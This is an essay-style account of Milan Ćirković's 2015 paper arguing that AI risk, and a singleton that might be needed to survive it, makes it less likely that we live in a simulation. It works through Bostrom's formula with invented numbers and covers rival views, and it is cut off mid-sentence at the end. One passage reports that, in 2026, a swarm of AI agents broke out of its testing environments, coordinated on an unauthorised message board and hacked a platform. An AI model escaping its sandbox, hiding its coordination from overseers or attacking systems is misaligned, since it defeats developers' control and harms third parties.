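# Milan Ćirković's "Linking simulation argument to the AI risk" (2015)

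## The simulation argument, AI risk and the setting of the paper

"Linking simulation argument to the AI risk" is a five-page paper by the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković, published in the journal *Futures* in September 2015. Ćirković argues that the danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) makes it less likely that we live in a computer simulation. If so, he concludes, "traditional" risks such as misused biotechnology, nuclear winter and supervolcanoes deserve higher priority than they otherwise would. In *Introduction*, the issue's opening editorial, Baum and Tonn (2015) summarise the paper as linking three seemingly unrelated subjects: AI catastrophe, global government and the possibility that our world is a simulation. All three already had a literature in 2015, much of it by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Ćirković takes most of his terms from that literature.

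Ćirković came to the subject from cosmology. In 2008 he was a speaker at the *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford group that Bostrom directed. The speakers' page lists him as a research associate of the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade and professor of cosmology at the University of Novi Sad. His research ranged from dark matter and star formation to astrobiology and risk analysis. That year he and Bostrom also edited a large essay collection. The institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* page describes it as the work of twenty-six experts on dangers from natural catastrophes and nuclear war to general AI. One chapter, *Observation selection effects and global catastrophic risks* (2008), has a section on the simulation argument. An observation selection effect is a bias in our evidence that arises because we had to exist to collect it.

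That bias gave Ćirković a separate reason to worry about natural disasters, one that holds whether or not anyone runs simulations. Nobody can look back on an asteroid strike that wiped out their own ancestors, so a count of past strikes leaves out the worst ones. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) points out that estimates based on such counts systematically understate how often catastrophes that destroy observers happen.

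### Bostrom's simulation argument

Bostrom published the simulation argument in 2003, in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, under the title "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" It assumes that mental states do not depend on brain tissue, so another physical system could also have them if it carried out similar computations. Greene (2018) states this assumption in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* and says that most philosophers of mind accept it. Anyone who rejects it can conclude that we are not simulated, since simulated people would then have no experiences, and we do.

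In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) define an ancestor simulation as one that a civilisation might run of its own history, or of variations on it, in enough detail for the simulated brains to be conscious. A civilisation is posthuman once it has developed the technologies that we can already see to be physically feasible, especially powerful simulation technology. It could then run very many ancestor simulations. Bostrom and Kulczycki repeat the 2003 paper's estimate that a mature civilisation with one planet's resources would need only a second, and under a millionth of its computing power, to simulate everything that humans have ever thought and felt.

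Bostrom (2025) stresses in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that a simulation need only contain enough detail to look real to the people inside it. Its operators could leave distant or microscopic things blank until somebody looked, so the estimate does not require an atom-by-atom copy of the universe.

From these premises Bostrom derives a disjunction. At least one of the following is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level of technology reach a posthuman stage.
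2. Almost none of those that do reach it run ancestor simulations.
3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

Bostrom often words the first possibility as a claim about our own species, that humanity will very likely die out before it becomes posthuman. This follows from the general claim because, if nearly every civilisation fails and we have no special reason to think ourselves an exception, we should expect to fail too. The claim that we live in a simulation, usually called the simulation hypothesis, is only the third possibility.

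The reasoning behind the disjunction is a head count. Three quantities go into it:

- f_P is the share of human-level civilisations that reach the posthuman stage.
- f_I is the share of posthuman civilisations that run ancestor simulations (Bostrom speaks of those "interested" in doing so).
- N is the average number of ancestor simulations that each of these simulating civilisations runs.

Suppose that on average H people live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman. Each civilisation then adds H people who live outside any simulation, and an average of f_P · f_I · N · H people who live inside one. Divide the simulated people by everybody, simulated or not, and H cancels. What remains is the fraction of all people with experiences like ours who live in simulations:

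f_sim = (f_P · f_I · N) / (f_P · f_I · N + 1)

The 1 in the denominator stands for the single unsimulated history. (Bostrom's 2003 text writes N with a bar and a subscript I, because it also uses a plain barred N for the average over all posthuman civilisations, including those that run no simulations. Bostrom and Kulczycki use N in that wider sense.)

Suppose, for illustration, that one civilisation in ten becomes posthuman, one in ten of those runs ancestor simulations, and each of these runs a million. The product of the three numbers is 10,000, and f_sim is 99.99%. For f_sim to fall to one half, the product would have to fall to 1, which means that only one civilisation in a million both survives and runs simulations, if each still runs a million. Somewhat lower values of f_P or f_I therefore make almost no difference to f_sim. An argument that AI risk lowers the chance that we are simulated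 has to make it more credible that f_P or f_I is close to zero.

We need one more premise to get from the fraction to a probability about ourselves. By Bostrom's "bland indifference principle", if most people with experiences like ours live in simulations, and nothing in our evidence indicates that we belong to the minority, we should think that we probably live in one too. A common reply is that we might be early, with all the simulations still to come. Bostrom answers in the FAQ that simulated people can't tell which generation they belong to either, so if everyone guessed that they were early, almost everyone would be wrong.

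Someone can accept every step of this argument and still deny that we are simulated, if they are confident that civilisations destroy themselves or that posthumans would find ancestor simulations pointless or immoral. Bostrom thinks we lack strong evidence for or against any of the three possibilities, and gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" without naming a figure. Greene takes him to recommend dividing probability equally among the three, which would give the simulation hypothesis one in three, while *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* cites a 2005 paper of his for a figure of about 20%.

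Evidence can change the initial probability, whatever it is, and Ćirković's argument relies on this. In the FAQ, Bostrom gives the example of discovering hazards that practically no civilisation avoids on the way to technological maturity. This would raise the probability of the first possibility and lower that of the other two. Advanced AI is an obvious candidate for such a hazard, though Ćirković's argument also involves what a civilisation might have to do to survive it.

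In 2011, Bostrom and Kulczycki reported a flaw in the formula. H cancels only if civilisations that run simulations had, on average, about as many people before the posthuman stage as civilisations that never run any. For example, a universe might contain two civilisations. In one, 99 billion people live and nobody ever builds a simulation. The other becomes posthuman after one billion people have lived, and simulates their history ten times. The formula gives 83% as the fraction of people who are simulated, but the true fraction is 10 billion out of 110 billion, or about 9%.

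Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs. The first is to assume that the populations do not differ by an astronomical factor, and they show that a limit of one million is enough. This limit is generous, because if simulating civilisations typically had 100 billion people before running simulations, the others would need an average of more than 100 million billion to exceed it. At a steady population of 20 billion, that would take about 100 million years. The second repair is to compare only people in our historical position, for example those whose birth was the billionth closest in time to the first one-megahertz processor. Each history that gets so far contains exactly one such person, however long it lasts, so the size of the doomed or abstaining civilisations no longer matters. *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, a later draft, identifies mistakes in both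 repairs and concludes that the corrected versions are much less impressive than they first looked.

The original formula goes wrong when a civilisation survives for a very long time while holding back from simulation technology. A government able to steer all AI development might produce such a civilisation, so the flaw is relevant to Ćirković's argument.

### Existential risk, AI catastrophe and the singleton

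*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gives the standard definition of existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", so extinction is only one form of it. A world war fought with conventional weapons, however terrible, falls outside the definition because humanity could eventually recover. By the time of the 2008 collection, Bostrom had redefined the idea in terms of generations, and *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) criticizes the resulting definitions. The broader term in the collection's title, global catastrophic risk, has a far lower threshold, which Baum (2009), in a review of the collection, gives as roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage.

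Bostrom's 2002 paper also ranks the ways in which intelligent life on Earth might come to a sudden end, roughly by probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first and nuclear war second. The third is that we live in a simulation and its operators shut it down, now called termination risk. The fourth is a badly programmed superintelligence. Bostrom offered the order only as a basis for discussion. He lists simulation and AI as separate risks, whereas Ćirković makes the probability that we live in a simulation depend on how AI turns out.

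Writers of this period usually used "AI catastrophe" to mean a disaster caused by a machine that had become far more intelligent than humans and had the wrong goals and the power to pursue them. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. Each improvement would reveal further ones, and the machines would soon far surpass human intelligence. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". In Bostrom's 2002 illustration, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The disaster results from a badly specified goal rather than malice. Nobody could measure how probable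 such a catastrophe was. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter in the collection that Ćirković co-edited, Yudkowsky (2008) warned readers against supposing too early that they understood AI.

"Singleton" is also Bostrom's term. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he uses it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify, and so might a superintelligent machine or a moral code that everyone follows because everyone enforces it. All of these could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent states may be unable to solve among themselves. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton.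 He also saw a danger that a bad singleton might last forever if its surveillance were good enough, since there would be no other states to overtake it or take in its refugees.

Baum and Tonn describe the singleton in Ćirković's paper as a global government, which is narrower than Bostrom's concept. The narrower reading probably suits this argument better. The singleton is meant to get humanity safely past the first dangerous AI, and a superintelligent machine could hardly fill that role, because somebody would already have had to build such a machine safely. Bostrom's definition also allows many singletons in the universe at once if they are far enough apart, and it excludes a government of the Earth if independent space colonies or alien civilisations are within reach.

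### The special issue of *Futures*

Ćirković's paper appeared in a special issue called "Confronting Future Catastrophic Threats to Humanity", edited by Bruce Tonn, who had co-edited an issue of the same journal on human extinction in 2009, and Seth Baum, the director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. They wanted the issue to be practical because they thought the existing literature had focused on why catastrophes matter morally, how to estimate their probabilities and how large the various threats are, and had given less attention to what people should do. They put out an open call to all disciplines and selected papers that fitted the theme on intellectual merit, without trying to balance the topics.

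They called the result "eclectic". The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's page for *Confronting Future Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* lists eleven items, including the editorial. A survey of public attitudes in four countries, in which 39% of respondents put the chance of human extinction within a century at 30% or more, is followed by three papers on computer technologies. Most of the rest deal with protective measures: refuges for small populations, food that does not depend on sunlight, ways to prevent or survive a nuclear winter, and larger ice caps. A paper on whether we live in a simulation looks out of place among these, though it arguably fits the practical theme because it gives advice about where resources should go.

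Ćirković's paper is the second of the three computer papers. In the first, Andy Majot and Roman Yampolskiy treat quantum computers as a catastrophic threat because whoever had them first could break some current encryption and spy on citizens, companies and states on a massive scale. Baum and Tonn say this may be the first analysis of its kind. As a concrete remedy, Majot and Yampolskiy propose developing quantum-safe encryption further and deploying it widely. The third paper is Miles Brundage's review of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book on the threat from advanced AI. Brundage broadly accepts the book's case that the threat is major, but he objects that it calls for speeding up safe technologies and slowing down dangerous ones with little guidance on which technologies to choose or how to do this. Ćirković's singleton would have to solve the same problem for every AI project in the world.

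## Ćirković's argument, step by step

This account rests only on the published abstract of Ćirković's *Linking simulation argument to the AI risk* (2015) and a paragraph about the paper in Baum and Tonn's editorial introduction to the issue. In the abstract, Ćirković notes that Bostrom formulated the simulation argument without reference to the AI that would make simulations possible, or to the existential risks that come with it. He claims that a "generic link" connects the argument to these risks, and argues that in a range of plausible cases its "net effect" is to make it less likely that we live in a simulation. The steps from the link to that conclusion come from Baum and Tonn. The formulas, numbers and objections that follow are reconstructions, and Ćirković may have answered some of the objections in the paper itself.

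In the editors' summary the argument has four steps:

1. Running simulations of humanity takes more advanced AI than causing a catastrophe does.
2. Avoiding an AI catastrophe may require a singleton, which would steer all AI development away from dangerous directions.
3. A singleton could also steer AI away from simulations of humanity.
4. It is therefore less likely that we live in a simulation.

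Step 1 is the claim that every civilisation on the way to ancestor simulations develops AI that could destroy it before it develops AI that could simulate it. Civilisations destroyed in the period between the two leave no simulations. Steps 2 and 3 concern the civilisations that survive this period.

The argument is most persuasive as a dilemma. If a civilisation never brings AI under unified control, AI destroys it before it can simulate anyone. If it does, a single body decides whether anybody may run ancestor simulations, and its refusal binds everyone. Few simulations are run in either case, so we do not need to know how many civilisations take each path. It also matters that the risk is "generic", because Bostrom's argument counts civilisations in general. A danger peculiar to Earth would barely affect the count, whereas one that every technological species faces could change it a great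 deal.

### Where the steps enter the formula

In Bostrom's formula, the simulated fraction f_sim depends only on the product f_P · f_I · N, the average number of simulated histories for each unsimulated one. AI catastrophe lowers f_P, the share of civilisations that become posthuman. A singleton that forbids simulations lowers f_I, the share of posthuman civilisations that run them. The following invented values show how much each change can affect f_sim.

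| Case | f_P | f_I | N | f_sim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 91% |
| AI destroys nine in ten of the civilisations that would have survived | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Only one posthuman civilisation in a thousand runs simulations | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 9% |
| The same abstention, but a million simulations each | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 99% |

At the starting point there are ten simulated histories for each unsimulated one, so f_sim is 10/11. The ratio falls to one to one in the second case and one to ten in the third. In the fourth case, 999 out of a thousand posthuman civilisations abstain, as in the third, but the remaining one runs so many simulations that there are a hundred simulated histories for each unsimulated one. The argument therefore works only if nearly all posthuman civilisations abstain or N is modest.

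A modest N is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation using one planet's resources could simulate more than a million histories of humankind every second. A civilisation that lifted its ban for a few hours could run enough simulations to outweigh an enormous number of civilisations that kept theirs. N might still be small if posthumans had little use for more than a few simulations, or if a singleton allowed historians a handful and forbade the rest. A singleton could therefore lower N as well as f_I.

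For the argument to work, both branches of the dilemma must rule out almost all simulations, as another set of invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all civilisations form singletons, and these never run a simulation. Of the other half, one in a thousand survives dangerous AI, one in ten of the survivors runs simulations, and each of those runs a thousand. Then f_sim is about 5%. If one in ten of the civilisations without a singleton survives instead, and nothing else changes, f_sim rises to 83%. The argument therefore requires that almost no civilisation survives without a singleton; it isn't enough for singletons to make survival more likely.

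Singletons also have an opposite effect, because one that saves its civilisation from AI raises f_P. If it then allowed simulations as freely as anyone else, we would move from the second case in the table back to the first, and f_sim would rise from 50% to 91%. Ćirković's phrase "net effect" suggests that he weighed opposing influences, possibly including this one. Either way, step 3 has to more than cancel the effect of the survival that step 2 provides, at least compared with a universe where singletons never form.

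Ćirković's argument works whether a singleton bans the technology for simulations or only its use. If it banned the technology, its civilisation would never count as posthuman in Bostrom's sense, so the ban would lower f_P instead of f_I, but the product of the two would be the same. Such a civilisation could also accumulate a vast unsimulated population over millions of years, which would upset the original formula. Bostrom and Kulczycki's second repair removes this apparent advantage for Ćirković by comparing only people at our point in history.

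### Does dangerous AI come first?

If simulations came first, an AI catastrophe would do little to reduce the number of simulated people. A civilisation could run its million histories and then destroy itself, and those people would still have existed. The argument therefore depends heavily on the order in step 1, and even a short period of simulation before the disaster would spoil it.

The order seems plausible, because an AI could wreck a civilisation by beating its defenders at a few things, such as breaking into computers or designing pathogens, while simulating that civilisation requires reproducing everyone's minds and a world that looks right to all of them. Events in 2026 are consistent with this order. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of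 its testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the platform Hugging Face. This was far from a catastrophe, but it showed AI systems acting against their developers' intentions when nobody could yet run anything like an ancestor simulation.

*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) also connects simulations to powerful AI. It restates Bostrom's first possibility as the claim that we will die out "before the creation of a powerful AI capable of creating detailed simulations". This wording assumes that creating simulations requires powerful AI. But Bostrom's argument needs only enormous computing power and a way to run a brain's computations on computers, and a civilisation might achieve both without building a superintelligence.

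The obvious way to do that is uploading, copying a biological mind into a computer. If a civilisation learned to scan and run brains before it learned to build dangerous AI, it could populate a simulation with copies or variants of them. One defence of Ćirković's argument is that uploads may themselves be the danger. Bostrom describes a "transcending upload", an uploaded mind enhanced until it is superintelligent, and says a singleton could arise if such a mind achieved world domination. A civilisation that could easily run one brain might produce such an upload well before it could run billions of brains with a convincing history around them.

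The second concerns the shortcuts that make simulations feasible. If the operators fill in details only when somebody looks, something has to track where billions of people are looking and supply the right details in time, consistent with everything they have seen before. It is hard to imagine human programmers doing this by hand. An AI that could do it could probably also do great harm outside the simulation.

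These replies make step 1 likely as a general tendency, but they do not show that it holds for every civilisation, and the exceptions matter when N is large. If one civilisation in a thousand reached simulations by a safe route and ran a million of them, there would be a thousand simulated histories for each unsimulated one, even if the other 999 civilisations ran none.

### Does safety need a singleton?

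The case for step 2 starts from arms races, which Bostrom puts first on his list of problems for a singleton to solve. A developer who stops to make a system safe may lose to one who does not, and a single reckless project could cause a disaster that affects everybody. If so, voluntary restraint by most developers is no protection, and somebody must be able to stop the rest.

That conclusion would weaken if researchers found a method of building advanced AI that was both safer and no less capable than the alternatives. Developers would then adopt it out of self-interest, and competing states would need no common authority. Technical work might also make careless projects less dangerous to others, for instance if well-behaved AI systems could detect and contain badly behaved ones.

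States could also cooperate on a few matters and remain rivals on the rest. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), the leading AI scientist Yoshua Bengio called at the United Nations in September 2026 for international agreements to promote technical solutions that make AI safe by design. At the same meeting, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess the most advanced models.

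*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a more demanding plan. Under this draft treaty, a coalition of states would cap the computation used to train an AI system and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines the agreement. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and their verification, inspectors would have physical access to chips, and states outside the coalition could face sanctions and visa bans. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to police the research limits, for example through a technical body with staff from some of the signatory countries. It assumes that governments will not trust one another to enforce the rules on themselves. All of this requires several powers to keep cooperating even when one of them thinks it could win by cheating,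 but it does not require a world government.

If Ćirković can use "singleton" in Bostrom's broad sense, which covers a self-enforcing moral code, the term might also cover a treaty regime that no state could evade or leave. Step 2 then becomes much easier to accept, because almost any arrangement that reliably prevented dangerous AI everywhere would qualify. But the broad sense also weakens step 3. An inspectorate with a mandate to limit AI training might have no authority over ancestor simulations, which a world government could forbid by law.

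The draft treaty might block ancestor simulations as a side effect, because they need vast computing resources and inspectors who track the world's chips would have a good chance of noticing. But the treaty is meant to prevent the *premature* creation of superintelligence, and its restrictions would presumably loosen once people knew how to build such a system safely. A temporary pause does not lower f_I, because a civilisation that waits ten thousand years and then simulates its ancestors still counts as one that runs simulations. The abstention in step 3 therefore has to last as long as the civilisation does.

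Singletons might also be common among surviving civilisations even if survival doesn't require one. Bostrom points out that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to prevent others from catching up. A civilisation might get through the dangerous period by luck or good engineering and come under unified control later, and step 3 could then apply to it. Bostrom also sees a long historical trend towards larger political units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international organisations, which points to a singleton if it continues. However, he notes that widespread cryptography may make strongly centralised control harder.

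His judgement that life from Earth will more likely than not produce a singleton is still much too weak for this purpose. If 60% of posthuman civilisations are singletons that never simulate anyone, and the rest behave as in the table's starting case, f_I falls from 0.1 to 0.04 and f_sim from 91% to 80%. f_I would fall to 0.001, as in the third case, only if 99% of posthuman civilisations were singletons and none of them ran simulations.

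Humanity has nothing like a singleton today. The Center on International Cooperation describes AI governance in the autumn of 2026 as moving at three scales at once: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and United Nations processes that are still young. Governments are paying attention to AI, which came up in 128 of the 194 statements in that year's General Debate, up from five in 2022. But Michael Kratsios, who advises the White House on science, said at the Security Council that talks between countries must not "drift toward global governance", which is roughly what step 2 calls for.

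This doesn't refute step 2, which is about what survival requires, not whether people will do it. But if the dangerous period is close, humanity will probably enter it divided. If we survive it while still divided, we will have at least one example of a civilisation that survived without a singleton, and the first branch of the dilemma will look weaker than it does now.

### From "could" to "less likely"

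In their summary, the editors write that a singleton "may" be necessary and "could" steer AI away from simulations, yet they conclude that we are less likely to live in a simulation. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's page about the issue gives an even shorter version, in which the mere potential for global government lowers the probability. That possibility alone cannot lower it. A singleton could also order its citizens to run simulations, and nobody would infer from this that we are more likely to live in one.

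What the argument needs is a comparison. Let s be the share of posthuman civilisations that are singletons, a the share of singletons that run ancestor simulations, and b the share of other posthuman civilisations that do. Then

f_I = s · a + (1 − s) · b

A larger s lowers f_I only if a is smaller than b, meaning that singletons abstain more often than other surviving civilisations would. If both abstain equally often, the number of singletons doesn't affect f_I.

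There is a decent reason to think that a is smaller, even if singletons are no less inclined to run simulations. A divided civilisation produces no simulations only if every member abstains. Suppose a hundred states or companies can run ancestor simulations, and each has an independent 5% chance of ever doing so. The chance that all hundred abstain is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the civilisation will almost certainly produce simulations even though nearly all of its members have no interest in them. A singleton with the same 5% chance makes the decision only once, so in this example a is 0.05 and b is about 0.99.

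This is probably the best support for the inference, but the hundred decisions might not be independent, since members of one civilisation share a culture and may share its moral objections. A singleton also need not use all its power. Bostrom allows for singletons that contain many different independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and for ones that enforce only a few background conditions. A singleton that guarded only against AI catastrophe would still contain a hundred potential simulators, so *a* would rise back towards *b*.

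The comparison also leaves out the size of the simulation programmes. The formula multiplies f_I by N, and a singleton that chose to run simulations could put its whole civilisation's resources into them. If it ran twenty times as many as a divided civilisation, the 5% of singletons that simulate would produce about as many simulated histories as the 99% of divided civilisations, and the advantage would disappear. Ćirković therefore needs singletons to run fewer simulations on average, which is a stronger condition than being less likely to run any. Whether they would depends largely on their reasons for wanting or rejecting simulations, which the editors' summary does not give.

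A twenty-fold difference in inclination changes f_sim less than one might expect. With f_P at 0.1 and N at 1,000, f_sim is 99% in a universe of divided civilisations and 83% in a universe of singletons with the 5% inclination. If N is a million, both figures are above 99.9%. Each singleton controls only its own region of the universe, so one decision not to run simulations would not be enough to keep f_sim low. Civilisations unaware of one another would have to keep making the same choice.

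Ćirković's conclusion is easier to defend as a claim about our confidence in Bostrom's three possibilities than as a claim about particular values of f_P and f_I. For example, someone who gives each possibility a probability of one third might become only somewhat more confident that almost all survivors abstain, and raise that possibility to one half. If they divide the rest equally between the other two, their probability for the simulation hypothesis falls from 33% to 25%.

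A fall of this size is enough to make the simulation hypothesis "less likely". But the sentence that Baum and Tonn quote from the paper makes giving more resources to asteroid impacts and nuclear war conditional on a rational belief that "the probability of our living in a simulation is low". To put the simulation hypothesis below 5%, a reader would have to be more than 95% confident that almost all civilisations either fail before the posthuman stage or refrain from running simulations after reaching it. Two steps worded with "may" and "could" don't justify that much confidence.

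## The paper's reception and rival views on who would run simulations

Ćirković's paper seems to have attracted little discussion. Two web searches and a check of several reference lists found only brief mentions and no work that engages with its reasoning, though some may exist. *Business models for the simulation hypothesis* (Katsamakas, 2023) cites the paper for a remark that humans try to avoid catastrophic and existential risks, whether or not they live in a simulation. *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (Saad, 2023) includes it in a footnote on authors who take the simulation argument seriously. The paper is absent from the references of *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, which covers a closely related subject, and from the long list of commentary on Bostrom's website *The Simulation Argument*.

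Ćirković's 2008 chapter on observation selection effects has had more influence. Greene and Saad both cite it on the risk that simulators shut us down. Saad also cites it for a point close to step 3, the claim that a singleton could keep its civilisation from running simulations. Saad argues that if advanced civilisations generally decide against creating intelligent simulated beings, they probably have central control or rules that nearly everyone obeys. Otherwise somebody would run such simulations, because they would eventually take so few resources. On this argument, something like a singleton is close to necessary for a civilisation to abstain, but that gives no reason to expect that a singleton would abstain.

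### AI systems and aliens as simulators

Several writers expect AI to run simulations itself. In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, Alexey Turchin and colleagues replace Bostrom's three possibilities with two: either we live in a simulation, or simulators of every kind are absent or extremely rare in the universe. They think Bostrom's version depends too much on what our descendants do, since aliens or their machines could also simulate us.

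Aliens would have a reason to run simulations, because any technological civilisation will wonder why it sees no others (the Fermi paradox). It could look for the answer by simulating many possible civilisations and counting how many survive. A future AI might also rerun the period of its own creation under different starting conditions to learn what other AIs probably exist, how many of them are dangerous and which would make good trading partners. It might want dangerous AIs to suspect they are being tested, so that they would be afraid to harm anyone. Turchin and colleagues guess that this could take trillions of simulations.

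They accept that benevolent AIs might refuse to simulate a history as full of suffering as ours, but they expect indifferent and malicious ones to simulate it anyway. Refusals might then lower the probability that we are simulated from 99.999% to 99.9%. Almost everyone would still be in a simulation even if 99% of simulations disappeared, because there would be about 1,000 simulated people for each unsimulated one, down from about 100,000.

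Proposing aliens as the simulators doesn't by itself answer Ćirković, because a "generic" danger from AI threatens them too. Turchin and colleagues similarly concede that if human extinction were inevitable, that would be evidence that other civilisations are fragile as well. Aliens do change which kind of simulation matters, since f_I covers only ancestor simulations. A singleton might forbid those out of respect for its ancestors but still simulate other civilisations, possibly including ours, to find out how common intelligent life is.

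A misaligned AI is a more serious problem for the argument. *Our Reality*, a forum post from 2025, describes our world as the work of a "paperclip maximizer", the stock example of an AI that uses everything within reach to pursue an arbitrary goal. As this AI spreads through space, it expects to meet others like it. It wants to know in advance what they will value, to decide how many resources to put into weapons and what trades to offer. Evolution can produce a much narrower range of minds than the range of possible superintelligences, so the AI simulates many evolved species up to the point where they build a superintelligence, and notes which kind they are about to build. It stops there because going further would take more resources and a simulated rival might be dangerous.

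If this is right, the first branch of Ćirković's dilemma fails, because it assumes that a civilisation destroyed by AI leaves no simulations behind. The AI would instead outlive its makers and run simulations itself. In the earlier example, where singletons abstain and AI destroys nearly everyone else, f_sim was about 5%. If one in a hundred of the destructive AIs ran a thousand simulations of civilisations like ours, f_sim would be 83%, and more AI catastrophes would mean more simulated people.

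*Our Reality* also lists reasons for doubt. Superintelligences might be able to predict one another from game theory alone, or intelligent life might be so rare that they never meet. A commenter adds that engineers do not simulate cars or aircraft molecule by molecule. An AI that only needed to predict what humans would build could use far coarser models, perhaps with no conscious beings in them. This is probably the most damaging objection, because unconscious simulations add no observers to the count. The reply in the comments is that our world may also be coarse without our noticing.

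Another commenter points out that an AI with good values would also want to know whom it would meet. A singleton could therefore have the same motive to run simulations, especially if it relied on a superintelligence for its defence. Saad likewise expects large simulations to be useful to superintelligent systems with a wide range of goals, for example to predict human behaviour or test a plan before carrying it out.

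Katsamakas suggests that organisations might simulate universes for business reasons. They might run a simulation as an internal research project, sell access to it, or turn it into a platform on which others offer services. He argues that where such a business model is viable, Bostrom's second possibility is probably false, which makes the simulation hypothesis likelier provided that civilisations survive. This conflicts with the conclusion of Ćirković's paper, which Katsamakas cites, but less than it seems to. Katsamakas counts law and regulation among the constraints on such a business, and a singleton could impose both. Commercial demand is mainly evidence of how many simulations a civilisation without a singleton might produce.

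### Fear of being shut down

Greene gives a reason, unrelated to AI risk or world government, to doubt that we are simulated. Every computation inside a simulation runs on hardware in the unsimulated world. If simulated civilisations start ancestor simulations, and the people in those do the same, the demand for computing power grows without limit. Programmers today usually terminate a runaway program, and simulators could do the same. They could instead change the laws of physics, or people's psychology, so that nobody inside built a simulation, but a history altered so heavily would be useless for research.

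A civilisation that starts running ancestor simulations may therefore give its own simulators a reason to shut it down. It also has more reason than before to believe that it has simulators, because it now knows that at least one civilisation like it survives and wants to run simulations.

Greene works this out with an imaginary computer scientist, Margaret, who has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her past life. The program terminates any simulated Margaret who decides to run the program herself. Margaret cannot tell whether she is the original. Greene gives running the program a value of 1 if she is the original and −1 if she is not, and gives not running it a value of 0.

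Evidential decision theory judges an act partly by what it indicates about the world, and by that standard Margaret should not run the program. If she runs it, the original Margaret probably ran it too, and then nearly all Margarets are simulated. Causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about, and on some accounts it gives no stable answer. The surer Margaret is that she will refrain, the less likely she is to be simulated, and the safer the program looks. Greene thinks running it is irrational either way. If Margaret expects to refrain for reasons the original would share, she can infer that she isn't in one of these simulations.

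Nobody knows whether real simulators would behave like Margaret's program. Greene replies that scientists run an experiment only if the chance that it destroys us is tiny. If physicists had found even a 0.001% chance that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN would cause a giant implosion, only extreme rewards could have justified proceeding.

Greene also considers what happens if the technology becomes so simple that individuals can run ancestor simulations at home. Greene's answer closely resembles Ćirković's dilemma. Nuclear weapons and destructive nanobots might become just as easy to make, so a civilisation either learns to keep dangerous technology out of individual hands or dies. A civilisation that learns to do this can also control simulations.

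But a civilisation that fails to control nanobots is destroyed, whereas an unsimulated civilisation that fails to control simulations survives, because nobody is there to switch it off, and the people in its simulations count. Survival is therefore evidence that a civilisation can control weapons, but not that it controls simulations.

In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Harris uses Greene's idea to defend Bostrom's second possibility, that almost no posthuman civilisations run ancestor simulations. A civilisation inclined to create simulations should expect the people inside them to share that inclination. Sooner or later one of them will start what Harris calls a "back-breaking simulation", which needs more computing power than the hardware at the bottom can supply. Simulators closer to the bottom might also end a simulation early to protect themselves. Finding methods that need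 less computing power would not remove the danger, since a civilisation can measure only the resources in its own apparent world, from which it may learn little about the real hardware.

Harris thinks this motive works without any coordination, because each party has a compelling reason of its own to abstain from running simulations. This differs from climate change and nuclear weapons, where each state can gain from choices that leave everyone worse off. Harris adds that anyone able to run simulations would probably understand the risk, and that an advanced civilisation's survival so far suggests it takes such risks seriously.

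The contrast with climate change seems overdrawn, because coordination matters here too. Suppose two companies could run ancestor simulations, and one project would be enough to get their shared world shut down. A company that expects its rival to go ahead gains little by holding back, so it has a strong reason to abstain only if it trusts the rival to abstain too.

Bostrom's website *The Simulation Argument* makes a broader objection to Harris. Most people like us could still be simulated if "even a tiny fraction" of posthuman civilisations cared more about simulations than about their own safety, or if a few members of cautious civilisations occasionally ran simulations against their civilisation's interest. Turchin and colleagues similarly reply to Greene that some civilisations will accept the risk.

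A singleton would help with the second of these problems, since it could stop members who ignored the common interest. Greene and Harris give a reason, missing from the editors' summary of Ćirković's argument, for a singleton to forbid simulations even if it has no moral objection to them. The two ideas complement each other, but combining them makes AI risk less important, because singletons add little if self-preservation is enough to restrain divided civilisations. Singletons matter most where that motive is too weak to restrain everybody.

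It may be weakest for the AI in *Our Reality*. The simulations described there end at about the time a superintelligence appears, so an AI that has already spread across many star systems can be fairly sure that it is not in one of them. It might still be in another kind of simulation, but it has less to fear than a civilisation at our stage.

### A Drake-style estimate

Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2021), in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, approach the question through computing power. They compare their equation to Drake's, which multiplies a series of poorly known factors to estimate the number of alien civilisations in the galaxy. Their simplest version has three terms:

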